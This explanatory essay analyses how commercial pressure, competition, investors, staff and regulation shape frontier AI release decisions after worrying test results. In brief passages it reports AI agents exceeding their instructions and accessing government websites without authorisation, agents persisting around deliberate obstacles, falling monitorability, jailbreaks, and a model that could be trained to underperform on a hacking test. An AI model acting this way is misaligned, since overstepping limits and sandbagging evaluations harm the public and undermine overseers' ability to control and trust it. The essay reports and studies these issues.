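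On average, the company gets about 92 if it tests first and 80 if it doesn't, so the test is worth about 12 to it. Decision theorists call this the *value of information*. It comes entirely from cases where the result changes the company's choice. If the company would choose the same option whatever the result, the test is worth nothing for that decision, however accurate it is.

Now suppose the company bears only a tenth of the harm, because most victims are strangers who will never be able to make it pay. Harm then costs the company 200. Restricting access is worth more to it than full release only if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 12.5%. Withholding the model is never its best choice, because a restricted release would be worth 40 even if the model were certain to be dangerous. A flag still leads the company to restrict access, but the margin is small, with restricted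 release worth 74 and full release 72. The value of the test to the company falls from about 12 to about 0.1, so it has almost no reason to pay for it.

Real executives don't have such precise probabilities, and many care about harm their company will never pay for. But the example shows why better tests may not be enough. The test was equally accurate in both versions, and only the company's share of the harm changed.

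### Rivals and the pace of releases

Competition increases what a company loses by holding back. If customers would leave for a rival while the company waited, it might lose 40 instead of nothing, and holding back would then be better than restricted release only if the probability of danger were above 30%.

Developers' own rules are the best evidence that they take their rivals into account. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest standards if its rivals don't, and OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These documents show that competition changed what the companies promised, but not that it led them to release a particular model after a bad result.

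Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes two kinds of developer that might release a risky model. A "rushed reasonable developer" takes the danger as seriously as its critics do but believes that a more careless competitor will catch up if it waits. The other kind cares less about the danger and makes concessions only when its staff or outsiders push for them. Less burdensome safeguards are certain to help with the first kind, which will adopt whichever ones reduce the most risk for the burden they impose. The second kind may also need someone with enough influence to make it act. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, since a company that cares little about safety can also blame its competitors.

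Fast releases may make companies reluctant to delay a major new model but more willing to cancel a minor upgrade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model is a company's best product for only two months, a one-month delay uses up half that time. But a company that will soon have another model loses less by dropping this one, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to give up GPT-6.1 Astra.

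Sometimes a dangerous trait is also one that customers want. The Associated Press reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent is more useful at work, but it is also more likely to find a way around obstacles that someone put there on purpose.

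### Revenue and investors

Investors have an interest in an early release, but company law doesn't always require directors to put that interest first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's main business took the same form in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the change, and OpenAI agreed with them that its safety committee could halt a release even if the company's rules would otherwise allow it.

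Directors may be unable to use their legal authority. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board didn't dismiss him over a test result, and employees had reasons other than money for supporting him. But the episode must have shown later directors that they could lose their seats over a decision that upsets staff and investors.

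There is also some evidence that investors don't always prevent caution. On 30 November 2026, 20 days after a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks. A six-week delay is small for a company with other models to sell, so we can't infer much from it about what Anthropic would do if the delay might last a year. There seems to be no public case of an investor pressing a developer to release a model after a bad test result, but such conversations would be private, so this is weak evidence that they don't happen.

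### The people who bring bad news

In the worked example, 86% of flagged models are safe, so an evaluator who insists on restricting every flagged model will seem wrong about six times out of seven, even though restricting access was the right choice each time. Managers can see the lost sales but not the harm that the restrictions prevented. After a few such episodes, an evaluator might well start raising doubts more quietly.

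Safety staff at OpenAI have also complained that they lacked influence. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His account is better evidence about the company's priorities than about any one release, because he didn't describe a test result that managers had overruled.

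In its exit papers, OpenAI also threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and released former employees from the promise.

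Redwood Research argues that valuable employees can bargain for safety by threatening to quit, and that they can choose their demands well because they know which measures would help and can see whether the company carries them out. An outside critic who lacks this knowledge may win a concession that looks impressive but does little. Employees can bargain this way only while the company finds them hard to replace.

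### How a warning becomes routine

Commercial pressure can also change a company's estimate of the danger, which the worked example treats as settled before the company weighs it against money. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how this might happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed all seven crew members.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, identified what they thought was the cause, calculated that the ring could survive much worse damage, and declared the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with damaged rings, the engineers compared the damage with what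 they had already accepted. Each safe return seemed to confirm their reasoning, and they gradually accepted more damage.

Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Schedules and budgets had instead shaped how much risk everyone considered normal, so nobody had to decide to take more than that.

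The night before the launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings, and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. That launch had produced some of the worst signs of leaking gas. But gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and the engineers couldn't say how much the cold increased the danger. NASA managers objected strongly to the advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately. One of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat", and they withdrew the advice.

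The engineers' evidence was weak by NASA's usual standards, and the unease of OpenAI's expert testers in April 2025 was similarly weak evidence. Both organisations treated weak evidence of danger as a reason to proceed. A rule that doubt counts against a launch would have reversed both decisions.

Some recent AI releases resemble the early flights more than the last one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and it released GPT-6 Astra after a large fall in monitorability. Each time it described the problem publicly and gave reasons for the release, and it may have been right, but Thiokol and NASA had also given reasons each time. The risk of drift is greatest when a company judges each model mainly against the one before, because small declines can each seem acceptable and still add up to a large one.

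A threshold the company sets in advance protects against drift only if the company does not change it later. NASA's original standard was perfectly clear, since it allowed no damage.

### Reputation after an incident

Public incidents can make a company bear more of the harm it causes. In the worked example, a company that bears a tenth of the harm will never hold a model back. If an incident made it expect to bear half, through lost customers and new regulation, holding the model back would be the better choice once the probability of danger was above 40%.

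The incidents of summer 2026 seem to have had some effect of this kind. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press reported. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents.

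Concern for reputation restrains companies unevenly, though. A company's reputation suffers when people can see a harm and trace it to the company, and a break-in with a named victim is much easier to trace than a slight increase in the risk of an epidemic. Honesty can also hurt a company's reputation, because a company that searches its records for incidents and publishes them looks worse for a while than one that never searched.

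### A joint slowdown and an antitrust suit

If a company that waits would lose customers to its rivals, the obvious remedy is for all of them to wait together. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down and strengthening safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly that they agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

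Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that when competitors agree to develop products more slowly than competition would dictate, customers get less for their money, just as they do when competitors fix prices. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the alleged agreement was public. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lawyer argued that private deals between powerful companies are the wrong way to control a technology that "could kill us all".

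The companies can argue that four executives praising the same idea in public is not an agreement, and American courts generally require more than similar behaviour by competitors to prove one. But if the plaintiffs could prove an agreement, good intentions might not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that companies can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Courts have been more tolerant of technical standards that an industry sets through a fair process, so a shared method for testing models should be much safer legally than an agreement to pause.

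Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the work didn't need to wait for a waiver or a law. Each was partly right. A company can delay its own model because of its own test result without any antitrust risk, and OpenAI did so that same month. But a company that would wait only if its rivals also waited needs some assurance that they will, and the lawsuit makes seeking it riskier. A promise by federal officials not to sue would not by itself prevent lawsuits from private customers.

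### What the laws and agreements require

A law can change a company's decision by making a dangerous release more expensive or by giving an official the power to stop it. The main rules in force in late 2026 vary widely in how much they do either.

| Rule | Binding? | Does it require testing? | Does it require disclosure? | Can it require a different decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | Mainly to the European Commission | Yes, the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
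| EU code of practice | Only for companies that sign | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Mainly to the Commission | Yes, if the company itself finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only as the company's own framework provides | Yes, to the public and the state | Only if the company's own framework does |
| US pre-release cyber review | No | No, companies may volunteer | No, companies may volunteer | Not formally, though officials have obtained restrictions |
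| White House accord | No | Monitoring and an outside audit | To a committee of the company's board | It calls for repairs but not for delays |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

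For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. If the 100 in the worked example stood for $1 billion, the fine would count as a loss of 60. Full release is worth only 20 more than restricted release before counting the harm, so a one-in-three chance of the fine would cancel that advantage. The company would then restrict access if it saw any sign of danger.

The code of practice explains how a company can comply with the Act. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and calls for evaluators to have adequate access, which can include a version of the model with few safeguards, its written reasoning and its internal calculations. Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. They must also decide in advance what level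 of risk is acceptable and proceed only if the model's risk is within that level.

This comes closer than the other rules to requiring that a bad result change the decision. However, the company sets the acceptable level of risk and makes the first judgement. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, when staff may already be using a powerful model internally.

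In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. He then asked for the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended greater transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which largely follows that approach.

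Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which would have helped someone in Kokotajlo's position.

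The duty to follow the published framework is the part of the law most likely to change a release. If a company promises to withhold a model that crosses a set threshold, the state can now penalise it for breaking that promise. But companies decide what to promise. A company that writes "may consider" faces little risk of a penalty, and one that wrote something stricter can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may encourage companies to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.1 on the scale of the worked example, so the embarrassment of a public case would probably matter more than the fine.

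President Trump nearly signed a much stricter order on the US cyber review than the one now in force. The draft would have required a 90-day review before release, but he cancelled the signing on 21 May 2026 over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web. International competition thus weakened the rule, much as commercial competition has weakened some companies' frameworks.

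*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary process. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise a licensing system.

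Within weeks, officials were restricting releases anyway. The federal government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Later in June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first, and would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI complied, but said it didn't believe this "should become the long-term default" (Stratfor). The same day, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations.

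OpenAI had little reason to invent a restriction it disliked, so its statement is good evidence that government pressure changed its release, though not that a test result did. The classified test wasn't due until 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so officials couldn't have relied on the finished test in June. They may have seen other results, but the public can't check them.

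Critics with different politics have concluded that the review is voluntary only in name. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) both called it a de facto licensing system. Companies also can't plan around rules they haven't seen. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it by 13 October, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

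The secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the review is any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes public criteria for choosing trusted partners, and checks on the assessments by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money. A developer could train a model to do badly on a hacking test it had seen, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but not the rules for who gets access.

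NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. It points out that the order rules out licensing but creates what a licensing system would most need, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If Congress later wanted to make the review compulsory, it could build on that test.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

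The companies later agreed to deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each should also have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company will presumably hire and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that has tended to produce lenient reports in other fields.

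Under the accord, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems the auditors find. This could change a release if the committee insists on seeing the fixes first. But the company could also release the model, fix the problems a month later and still claim to have kept its promise.

Redwood Research warns more generally that a company adopting safeguards under outside pressure will choose the ones that satisfy outsiders with the least effort, and these may not be the ones that reduce the danger most.
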